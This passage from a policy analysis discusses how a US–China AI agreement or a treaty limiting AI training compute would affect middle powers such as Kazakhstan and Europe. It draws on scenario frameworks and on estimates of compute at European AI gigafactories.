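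China may like the two-seat council that other countries fear. In *The outcomes and potential implications of the Trump-Xi Summit 2.0* (Jerdén, Tiezzi and colleagues, 2026), the analyst Björn Jerdén counts American recognition of China as a great power of equal stature among Beijing's long-standing aims. A two-seat council would put that recognition in writing, so other countries might find it difficult to get Beijing to share the council later.

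Some countries gain from the US–China rivalry. Kyle Chan, now at Brookings, told the Associated Press that it gives power to "swing countries" that both sides are courting. Kazakhstan, for example, has an investment deal involving Nvidia worth up to $10 billion and received a record $2.8 billion of Chinese investment in 2025. But the former Kazakh diplomat Dana Masalimova calls Kazakhstan's position "very precarious" and does not want it to have to choose between the two powers. An agreement between them would spare Kazakhstan that choice but also reduce its bargaining power.

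### Whether middle powers can act together

Winter-Levy and colleagues sort the possible futures of middle powers by how fast frontier AI improves and how far the best systems are ahead of open or otherwise cheap ones. This gives four scenarios, called Adopt for Advantage, Transform or Die, Tiered Access and Chokepoint World. In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the gap is large, so the US government has both the means and the motive to restrict the best models. Middle powers then depend for leverage on what they can withhold from the supply chain.

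A treaty that limited training would slow progress at the frontier. If cheap models could then catch up, middle powers would be in a better position than in Chokepoint World, and many would have a selfish reason to support the limit. But if the treaty also stopped other countries from training or publishing comparable models, the gap would persist, and middle powers would still depend on the United States and China for the best systems. Middle powers may therefore care as much about access to existing models as about the limit itself.

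Brookings argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone but that together they can keep real technological choice. Their behaviour so far makes joint action doubtful. Carnegie's study finds some governments building national models and others looking for a chokepoint or concentrating on adoption, while many have not yet made a serious effort. Few want the same thing from Washington, which makes it easy to offer them separate deals. Europe's objections to the Pax Silica plan show that middle powers can at least resist together when an American text threatens a shared interest.

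### Would most states welcome a limit?

Many supporters of the bilateral-first plan would answer that third countries' complaints are irrelevant, because most governments would welcome any limit that the two powers accepted. The European statements fit this view. García Herrero complains that calls for control were ignored at the summit, and the United States and China have so far excluded other countries only from talks, not from a halt. Other governments would probably welcome a real limit much more warmly than they did an incident channel.

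But Europe is also investing in computing centres that would let it develop advanced AI independently. The European Commission has described one of these "gigafactories" as having around 100,000 advanced AI chips. If each chip ran at the speed of an H100, training a model there would reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours. Europe could still use the centres to run existing models, but its governments would find it easier to accept the limit before they had spent €30 billion on the centres than afterwards.
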